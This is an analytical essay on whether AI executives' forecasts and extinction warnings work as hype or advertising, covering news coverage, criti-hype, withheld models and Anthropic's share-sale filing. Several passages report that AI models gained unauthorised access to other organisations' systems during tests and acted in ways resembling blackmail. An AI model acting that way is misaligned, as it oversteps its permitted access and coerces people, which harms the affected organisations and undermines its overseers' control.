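People profit from both answers, so a speaker's interest doesn't by itself show that he is wrong. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, either will or won't be on sale by the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner gains if people expect it by then, and Marcus gains if they don't. If an interest were enough to make a forecast false, both answers would be false, which is impossible. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check his evidence more carefully, but listeners still need that evidence to decide who is right.

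## Why news media repeat dramatic claims

Most people learn about singularity forecasts from the news, so what they hear depends on which forecasts journalists repeat and how they word them. Journalists can report a forecast without believing it. An article that says "Amodei predicts mass unemployment" is accurate as long as he predicted it, even if unemployment never rises. The outlet can therefore run a story about a famous man and a threat to people's jobs with little risk of having to print a correction.

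Checking a forecast takes much more work than repeating it. A reporter who wants to know whether AI could put a tenth of all workers out of a job has to find a labour economist, understand the answer and perhaps study employment data. Suppose she can write four articles a day that repeat executives' remarks, or one that tests a remark against evidence. If her outlet depends on advertising, that one article must attract four times as many readers as each of the others to earn as much as all four, and a rival may publish the remark before she finishes. Many outlets also have fewer people who could do the checking. J. Scott Brennen, who led an early study of AI coverage, told the European Journalism Observatory that it developed while the media were cutting specialist reporting, including on science and technology.

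### "CEO said a thing!"

In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, the journalist Karl Bode defines the title phrase, which he presents as his own, as repeating an executive's claims "with absolutely no context, correction, or challenge whatsoever". Reporters who write these low-effort articles don't dispute the claim, mention the executive's earlier false predictions or consult an independent expert, and they never go back to see whether the claim came true. The essay was circulating among business journalists by March 2026, when Roush (2026) quoted it in *The problem with "CEO says" journalism*.

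One of Bode's examples is a TechRadar headline that said Altman had predicted "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" for that year. The headline treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing.

Bode offers two explanations for such articles that are hard to reconcile. He says consulting experts slows publication and reduces an outlet's traffic. But he also doubts that many people read these articles, and suspects they exist to please advertisers, event sponsors and the executives themselves. His examples can't show which explanation is right, because he picked them to illustrate his complaint.

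*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials from the website Upworthy, which compared about 105,000 versions of its stories. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it. This effect is small, because people clicked only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If 100,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would add about 35 clicks to roughly 1,500. But changing a word takes almost no effort, and an outlet that publishes thousands of headlines can get this gain on each one.

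The stories were not specifically about AI, and a negative word isn't the same as an exaggerated claim. Still, the result suggests that editors have more reason to feature mass unemployment, or the extinction warnings of September 2026, than cures for disease. It doesn't explain why outlets also print cheerful predictions, such as Musk's promise of robot surgeons and immortality, which Bode found in a Fortune headline, but the speaker's fame may matter more in those cases.

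### Whom reporters quote

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC (2025), counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream outlets between January 2022 and July 2025, about 225 a day. To estimate how much AI coverage comes from the industry, researchers usually take a sample of articles and count the sources.

In 2018, Brennen and two co-authors analysed eight months of AI articles from six British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This was four years before ChatGPT, when few executives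 were forecasting AGI within a year or two, so the media's habit of following industry announcements is older than the present forecasts.

A later study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), found more industry voices in *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry figures "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if expertise normally came from inside a company.

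Her figure doesn't show that the industry's share has doubled since 2018, because she studied a different country and counted people quoted in one newspaper. She also doesn't say how many articles she read. Counting quotations doesn't show whether reporters believe the people they quote, since a reporter can quote an executive to challenge him.

Studies of tone are more favourable to journalists. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found that their coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses of AI than on speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. That last finding fits Bode's complaint about missing experts, but the study suggests that he overstates how often the best-known newspapers leave them out.

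Those newspapers are not typical, however. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that most people get their news from free websites, while much research covers newspapers that charge for access. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets on several continents, for language that credits AI with a human-like mind. Such language was not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions. So the media don't hype AI uniformly, and readers' impressions will depend heavily on which outlets they read.

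### One interview, many headlines

Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs shows how a claim can change as outlets repeat it. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent in the next one to five years. Amodei said this *could* happen, the "half" referred only to entry-level white-collar jobs, and his ranges allowed for unemployment as low as 10 per cent and a timeline as late as May 2030.

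In the article, these figures are the journalists' paraphrase of Amodei. The article quotes him describing a future with a cure for cancer, rapid economic growth and a balanced budget, in which "20% of people don't have jobs". The journalists called this "one very possible scenario". The word "bloodbath" in the headline was also theirs, and it appears in none of their quotations from him.

Several outlets then wrote about the interview. Quartz kept "could", the full range and the dates. Tom's Hardware gave only the top of the range in its headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cause up to 20% unemployment*, and TechRadar's summary of *Are white-collar jobs at risk from AI?* said that unemployment "could spike to 20%". Neither is false, but 10 per cent would have fitted the forecast just as well. Slashdot's headline, *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*, made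 the forecast more extreme by changing "could" to "will" and dropping "entry-level", although the text underneath kept both qualifiers.

A small change of wording can also make the number ambiguous. That November, Gallatin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Threatens White-Collar Jobs* that AI could cause "a 10-20% spike in the nation's unemployment rate". If the rate starts at 4.2 per cent, a rise of 10 to 20 per cent takes it to about 4.6–5.0 per cent, a mild downturn, while a rise of 10 to 20 percentage points takes it to about 14–24 per cent, which is worse than any forecast Amodei gave Axios.

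The deadline also slipped. In 2026 the Miami Herald still gave the timeline as "one to five years". Counted from Amodei's interview, that period ends in May 2030, but readers who count from the day they read the article will put the end at least seven months later. Amodei may be responsible for some of the change himself. In January 2026 he returned to the subject in a long essay, and Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will be eliminated" within one to five years.

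Two days after the interview, CNN asked a labour economist about Amodei's claims, something Bode says reporters avoid. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025), Aaron Sojourner of the Upjohn Institute said that Amodei's scenario of high unemployment and fast growth would require labour productivity to jump by about 30 per cent, which he called "wildly unprecedented". If the number of employed people falls from 96 in every hundred workers to 80 while output rises by 10 per cent, each remaining worker has to produce about 32 per cent more. Sojourner noted that productivity grew by only 2 to 3 per cent when computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s.

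The original Axios article quoted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and an essay by Altman, but no independent economist. Later that week, Axios's newsletter added that many economists expected a less extreme outcome. A reader who saw only the interview would not have known that these economists disagreed.

### What happened to the forecast

Bode considers Fortune one of the worst outlets, but in July 2026 it checked the claim against data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, reported an analysis by Peter McCrory, who runs economic research at Amodei's company. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June. McCrory found that it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year. But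 he also found that employers had slowed their hiring of young workers in the most exposed jobs, the group Amodei had said would be affected first.

The forecast did not come true in its first year, but it could still come true by May 2030. McCrory's evidence counts most strongly against the early part of Amodei's range and less against 2029, because AI may be able to do much more by then.

Amodei also gave reporters new material by changing his emphasis. In May 2026 he argued that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. The following month he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his May remarks. Its headline attributed the word "bloodbath" to Amodei,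 although Axios's journalists had chosen it.

### Dismissal sells too

CNN's article was an opinion column that also scrutinized Amodei's warning. It compared him to the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making will ruin the world economy, and described his warning as more like an advertisement than a public service. Slashdot shared the column with its readers using the phrase "part of the AI hype machine".

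The columnist fairly complained that Amodei had cited no research for his estimate that half of entry-level jobs could disappear. But she cited none for her own claim that chatbots were good at summarising documents and writing "dumb emails", though "they hit their limits fast". By the summer of 2026, AI was solving long-standing mathematical problems and writing most of Anthropic's new code. Her doubts about mass unemployment have held up so far, but her description of AI's abilities was out of date within about a year. A reader who remembered only the word "hype" would have doubted forecasts of AI progress as much as forecasts of mass unemployment.

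Sceptical columns about AI and jobs kept appearing. In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. A word like "wipeout" may attract readers to a sceptical headline as easily as to an alarming one, and an attack on a famous executive benefits from his fame just as an interview does.

News media can avoid checking claims even when they take a neutral position. In *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Axios criticised the two companies for "trading in hype and doom" and suggested that the truth probably lay somewhere in the middle. But if one executive predicts 20 per cent unemployment and another predicts no change, their disagreement does not make 10 per cent likely.

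### Do people trust what executives tell them?

Many people who read these reports already distrust the speakers. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. It asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how much they trusted various groups "to tell you the truth about generative AI", and counted the top four points as trust.

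| Share who trust each group to tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Their own chief executive (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| Friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |

In the survey, Americans were about twice as likely to trust scientists and AI researchers as to trust chief executives. Hassabis is both a researcher and a chief executive, so whether people trust him may depend on how a journalist introduces him. But the survey covered chief executives of every kind, and people may trust those who run AI companies more or less than others.

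TechSpot reported that a CNBC and Generation Lab poll in August 2026 asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65 per cent distrusted each leader, and only 35 per cent trusted the highest-rated, Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) used a broader question, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?", and found that 79 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not trust them to do so. These questions were about conduct, and someone could easily think that Altman will behave badly and still believe his account of what AI can do.

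Many people seem to believe part of what the executives predict. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as did a larger share of every younger group. About 27 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, although research suggests that such losses are much rarer than people think. Axios blamed alarming headlines and predictions of a "bloodbath" for part of the gloom. That is plausible, but a poll can't separate the effect of headlines from that of difficulty finding work. Unemployment among graduates under 29 has risen from 3.1 per cent before the pandemic to 3.7 per cent since 2022.

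## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

In 2025 a CNN columnist compared Amodei's warning about jobs to an advertisement, and by September 2026 critics were saying the same about warnings of human extinction. Saying that a product might kill its users is an unusual way to advertise it, but it can still make the product look impressive. Anyone who says that AI may soon be too powerful to control is also saying that it will be very powerful.

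Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this kind of talk "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists who believed a company's claim that its product would change everything, but said the change would be terrible instead of wonderful. This gave the critics an important subject, and it helped the company because they were also telling the public that its product worked.

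Critics now apply the term to people inside the AI companies. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technology that could wipe out humanity must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors want powerful technology.
3. AI companies know this.
4. So when people at these companies warn of extinction, they are selling.

Two writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it "can surely handle some work emails". He notes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since Musk and others called for a pause in its development in March 2023. Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is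 an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to exist, because conscientious people can persuade themselves that if someone is going to build a machine that could kill everyone, they should build it first.

### Profitable, insincere or false

Suppose a company that sells flood insurance warns a town that its river will flood. The warning may well bring in customers. The company may have issued it for that reason, or because its engineers had measured the river, and in either case the river may or may not flood. Critics of AI warnings often fail to distinguish whether a warning is profitable, whether it is sincere, and whether it is true, although a warning can be profitable without being insincere or false.

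Serazio claims only that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and he allows that the risks may be real. Seymour thinks the warnings are false, but he doesn't doubt that the people who make them believe what they say. Newport also treats the belief as sincere but mistaken. He thinks Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets of a digital deity that will either heal the world or destroy it. So none of these three critics has to assume that companies warn of extinction because they know it sells, and without that assumption the word "advertising" describes only an effect of the warnings.

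There is some evidence that the fear is real. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who spent time at Anthropic in 2023, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there. He felt like a food writer sent to a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Anthropic's employees knew they were talking to a reporter, so this is weaker evidence than private remarks would be. Warnings of this kind are also older than the companies. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, when nobody had an AI company to promote, and MIRI has no AI product to sell. Ball overstates the industry's role when he calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The industry did not invent the story, though it has spread it much further than MIRI could.

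Whether the warnings are false depends on what the machines are like, which Seymour also addresses. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers say a model "wants" something because this helps them predict what it will do, but he says they then start treating the want as a real cause that could produce further wants, such as a desire to avoid being switched off. He thinks criti-hype exploits this confusion.

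Seymour is right that the word "goal" can mislead, but a machine can do harm without an inner life. A chess program has no desires and still beats nearly everyone who plays it. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and those organisations had the same problem whether or not the models wanted anything. Anthropic reported that it found no evidence of its models pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them. That supports Seymour's narrower point that these systems have not been seen to develop ambitions of their own. It is less reassuring about future systems, which people will make much more capable and give longer tasks.

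A critic who calls a warning criti-hype has to show that it relies on exaggerated claims about the technology, not just that someone profits from it.

### Does danger sell?

A machine that could kill everyone would have to be powerful in some sense, but not necessarily useful. A car with faulty brakes is dangerous because it works badly. An AI system might help someone make a weapon and still get a company's invoices wrong, so Serazio's joke about work emails doesn't quite follow. The extinction warnings also concern future machines, which matter more to investors than to customers, who can try this year's model themselves.

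Companies in other dangerous industries have rarely advertised the danger. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, and nuclear companies don't sell power stations by describing meltdowns. AI companies mostly avoid the subject of danger in their commercials too. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other commercials offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear were the best way to sell AI, the companies' marketing departments would probably use it more.

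There has been at least one exception, an Anthropic commercial from July about asking the "hard questions" about AI. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) described it as implying that the technology might kill everyone. The commercial is the most direct evidence that Anthropic thinks its worries can improve its image, but it promotes the company's conscience more than the power of its AI. An article in The State of AI describes this use of risk as product differentiation, which sets Anthropic apart as the careful company among reckless ones. A bank worried about fraud or a hospital worried about errors might well prefer to buy from such a company. Warnings seem more likely to earn money this way than by attracting customers with the prospect of extinction.

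The same warnings can also lower an AI company's value if they make a ban more likely. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $10 trillion if its plans succeed and nothing if they fail, and they put the chance of success at 15 per cent. They should value it at $1.5 trillion. Its chief executive then gives a frightening speech that persuades them the machines will be more capable than they thought, and they raise the chance to 18 per cent. If the speech also persuades them that there is a one-in-five chance of a ban, which would leave the company worthless, its value falls to $1.44 trillion. The speech raises the company's value only if the extra chance of a ban is below about 17 per cent.

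### Two models held back

Warnings about a particular model are easier to judge than warnings about extinction, because other people can test the model. Twice in seven years, an AI company has attracted worldwide attention by withholding a model.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage a user gave it, much more fluently than earlier programs could. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared "malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop the model. Many others in the field were scornful. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*.

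OpenAI released bigger versions in stages and then the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Holding back the full model had probably protected very little. Two graduate students had already built their own copy of it. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August.

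The mockery was only partly fair. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, though many headlines left this out. But the fear was out of proportion to what the model could do, and the publicity came at a useful time. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The warning made OpenAI better known, but nobody has shown that it helped bring in the money.

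In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because it was very good at finding software flaws, which attackers use to break into computers. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software so that they could fix the flaws first.

This time outsiders confirmed much of what the company had said. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested whether the model could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network, because nobody was defending the simulated one.

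In November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. This is a serious criticism of Glasswing, whose purpose was to get software repaired, but it is weaker evidence that the warning was exaggerated, because a real flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it. Some of the outstanding reports may turn out to be mistaken or trivial, but the count doesn't show how many.

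VulnCheck also supplied figures for the whole software industry, which Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). People had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of them, roughly the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also about doubled.

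Danger and usefulness are also hardest to separate in the case of Mythos. A company that wants to secure its software needs a model that is good at finding flaws, so the warning described what such a customer would pay for. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting access, which makes the warning look more sincere. But it may not have given up many, because it has since admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computing power can't serve everyone anyway. The warning about Mythos may have been good advertising, but it was much better founded than the one about GPT-2.

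### The September warning

A major test of the advertising theory began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that many executives and senior researchers play down their fears to the press but express them in private. If he is right, they are doing the opposite of what an advertiser would do, but outsiders have only his word for what he heard.

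Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Seymour describes the reply as officially sanctioned, whereas Stanciuc calls it unprompted. Either way, it would have been an odd advertisement, since customers would learn from it that a company seen as careful had no plan for the main danger.

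Other researchers joined in. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, thought more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views.

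As the story spread, some reports confused the estimates. Coxon had said that people at the companies thought AI *could* kill everyone by about 2030, but gave no probability. Hubinger gave a personal probability for a period ending in 2036. *Chamath Palihapitiya* (Duprey, 2026), an article about the investor, attributed the figure of more than 10 per cent to the researcher who had resigned.

Politicians and officials treated the warning either as a reason to act or as a nuisance. On 9 September Senator Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about lost jobs and the end of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official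 Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported that he thought free markets, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm. He said the post fed "fear of data centers, fear of change".

Michael had his own interests. He runs the Pentagon's effort to make the armed forces adopt AI faster, and he had helped lead talks with Anthropic that collapsed when the company insisted on limits on military use. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael's remarks show that a very large customer saw the warning as an obstacle to selling AI, but they contain no evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

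### Help or harm to the share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If warnings of extinction attract investors, as the advertising theory holds, a warning with 169 million views should have helped the company.

Several people who follow share sales thought the warning was a disaster. On 11 September Chamath Palihapitiya said on the podcast *All-In* that Anthropic was "almost like Philip Morris", the cigarette maker. He imagined such a company saying openly that its product kills people while leaving this out of its investor documents. David Sacks argued on the same podcast that Anthropic would have to repudiate its researchers or admit that it shared their fears, and that either choice threatened the sale. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* also said the warning could complicate the sale. In Semafor's *How do you price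 the end of the world?* (2026), business journalists called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wrote a spoof list of warnings for Anthropic's lawyers.

Sacks had accused Anthropic a year earlier of spreading fear to win favourable regulations. The two accusations are compatible, because the same fear could help the company with policymakers and hurt it with investors. But a critic who makes both has to accept that the warnings do Anthropic some harm.

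Coxon is a poor example of someone talking up his own shares, because he had little to gain from a higher share price. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received his equity, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave it up to leave. How much a resignation like this should count as evidence is a separate question.

What happened in November does not settle whether Coxon helped or harmed Anthropic, because nobody can observe the price investors would have paid if he had left quietly. In September Duprey wrote of a possible valuation of $2.3 trillion, and the eventual price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about a third less. Someone who thinks the warning did harm could point to that gap. But the higher figure was only speculation, and Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue for July to September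 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous three months, and called this poor growth by the company's own standards. Someone who thinks the warning helped could reply that Anthropic still raised more money than any company had in a first sale of shares.

### What Anthropic told investors

If warnings of extinction work as advertising, Anthropic should have emphasised them in its prospectus, the document a company writes for people who may buy its shares. Anthropic had to publish this document, known in the United States as a Form S-1, before its share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version came out on 26 October.

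Journalists and commentators picked out these passages on the danger of AI and on AI's part in building AI:

| Subject | Anthropic's words | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Nolan |
| AI acting alone | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | Nolan |
| Work that AI does on AI | Models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" | Nolan |
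| Speed | Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures | Mills |
| Recursive self-improvement | "closing the loop" | Mowshowitz |

Two readers drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Facebook's owner, Meta. In it, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as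 routine, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Mills and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because they compare the prospectus with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' filings, most of which warn about competition and regulation, and by that standard any mention of the end of humanity is extreme. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The prospectus's wording, "could pose", is much weaker, since it would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million.

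The length of the section is a poor measure of how much Anthropic wanted to talk about extinction. It filled about 94 of roughly 300 pages, but it also covered the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei's reputation and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. Companies have a legal reason to make such lists long, because investors will find it harder to sue over a danger the company has plainly described. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the sentence about existential risk in the document even if nobody at the company believed it, particularly after Hubinger's post. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026) shows that such a warning was in the draft by late September. It may have been there since June, or Anthropic may have added it after Coxon's posts.

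So the presence of the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. Anthropic's placement of it is more informative. A company that thought extinction would attract buyers could have featured it in the account of its mission and plans, and Mowshowitz's reading suggests that Anthropic did not. Anthropic quietly admitted the fear, which was one of the options Sacks had described, by acknowledging that the concern exists "within our organization".

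Anthropic did promote the power of its machines. According to Mowshowitz, its central business plan is to have its AI build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. That is compatible with Amodei's call a month later for a speed limit on the whole industry. But Anthropic evidently expected investors to fund this plan without much discussion of its risks.

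This counts against the idea that Anthropic uses the fear of extinction to sell shares. It leaves open whether the company uses that fear to attract customers who want a careful supplier or recruits who want their work to matter, since neither group is likely to read a prospectus.

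## How much to discount a forecast from someone who profits

Listeners who dismiss a forecast because the forecaster profits from it usually reason as follows:

1. The founder of an AI company gains if people believe that superintelligence is near.
2. People who gain from a belief often encourage it whether or not it is true.
3. So when she says that superintelligence is near, her word is only weak evidence that it is.
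4. So superintelligence is not near.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A river may flood even though an insurer profits from warning that it will. The fourth step is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from.

The source of a claim does matter when listeners have nothing else to go on. If the insurer publishes its engineers' measurements of the river, its profit on the policies hardly matters. A founder's shares matter when she says that an unreleased model is astonishing, but not when her company's AI produces a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. Williams thinks that company leaders who expect superintelligence "should not be completely dismissed", because unlike Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, they have built a huge industry on technology that demonstrably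 works. That record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI can do now, but a weaker reason to trust their dates for superintelligence.

### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and can say anything she likes. The listener knows how her interests differ from his and takes that into account.

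Suppose a founder knows how far AI will advance in five years on a scale from 0 to 100, and investors think every number is equally likely. She wants them to act as if the true number were 10 points higher than it is. If they believed any exact number she gave, she would add 10 to the true one, so they can't take exact numbers from her at face value.

But she can credibly tell them whether the number is above or below 30. Investors will guess the middle of the range she names, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the true number is 30, she would like them to guess 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so she doesn't care which message she sends. She prefers the lower guess if the number is below 30 and the higher guess if it is above, so she tells the truth. If she wanted investors to overshoot by 25 points or more, nothing she said could inform them.

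A speaker with a stake in what her listeners believe can still inform them, but what she tells them becomes less precise as their interests diverge. An investor who hears "AGI in two years" might reasonably infer that the company's research is going well but disregard the two-year timeline. Real founders have slightly more reason to be careful than the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, since a missed date can lead to lawsuits and lost trust.

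### An invented example

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the estimated chance of superintelligence within five years is 20 per cent before a founder gives her forecast. She will say "soon" 95 per cent of the time if it is coming within five years and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, superintelligence would arrive within five years in 200, and she would say "soon" in 190 of them. It would not arrive in that time in the other 800, and she would say "soon" in 640 of those. She would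 therefore be right in 190 of the 830 cases where she said "soon", or about 23 per cent.

Suppose another speaker would lose a lot by saying "soon". He says it 60 per cent of the time when it is true and only 10 per cent when it is false. In the same 1,000 situations, he would say it 200 times and be right 120 times.

| What the listener observes | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New chance of superintelligence |
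|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder says "soon" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Founder stays silent | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Speaker who pays says "soon" | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Speaker who would have to pay stays silent | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |

The founder's forecast is very weak evidence, but it still raises the chance by three points. A listener who goes below 20 per cent because the founder stands to profit has over-corrected. Her silence would be far more informative than her forecast, because she has every reason to speak. For the same reason, listeners should give more weight to a founder's forecast when she moves her date later than when she repeats it.

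A founder's forecast should make people more doubtful only if founders are more likely to make it when it is false. This could happen if they promise most when their research is going badly, perhaps because they have no results to show investors. If they said "soon" 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 95 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it would lower the probability that it is true from 20 to about 17 per cent. Critics who want to treat a forecast as evidence against itself need to argue for something like this, not just point out that the founder is rich.

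Agreement among founders is weaker evidence than it seems. If four founders with the first founder's habits each said "soon" for independent reasons, the chance would rise to about 33 per cent. But the heads of the AI companies compete for the same investors and read one another's essays, so four forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

### Resignations and signatures

A costly signal is an act that someone would be unlikely to take without believing the claim it supports. The act must demand a greater sacrifice from people who don't hold the belief than from people who do. Giving up shares in an AI company over fears of extinction fits this well, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years believes he is giving up much less than someone who expects the company to prosper for decades.

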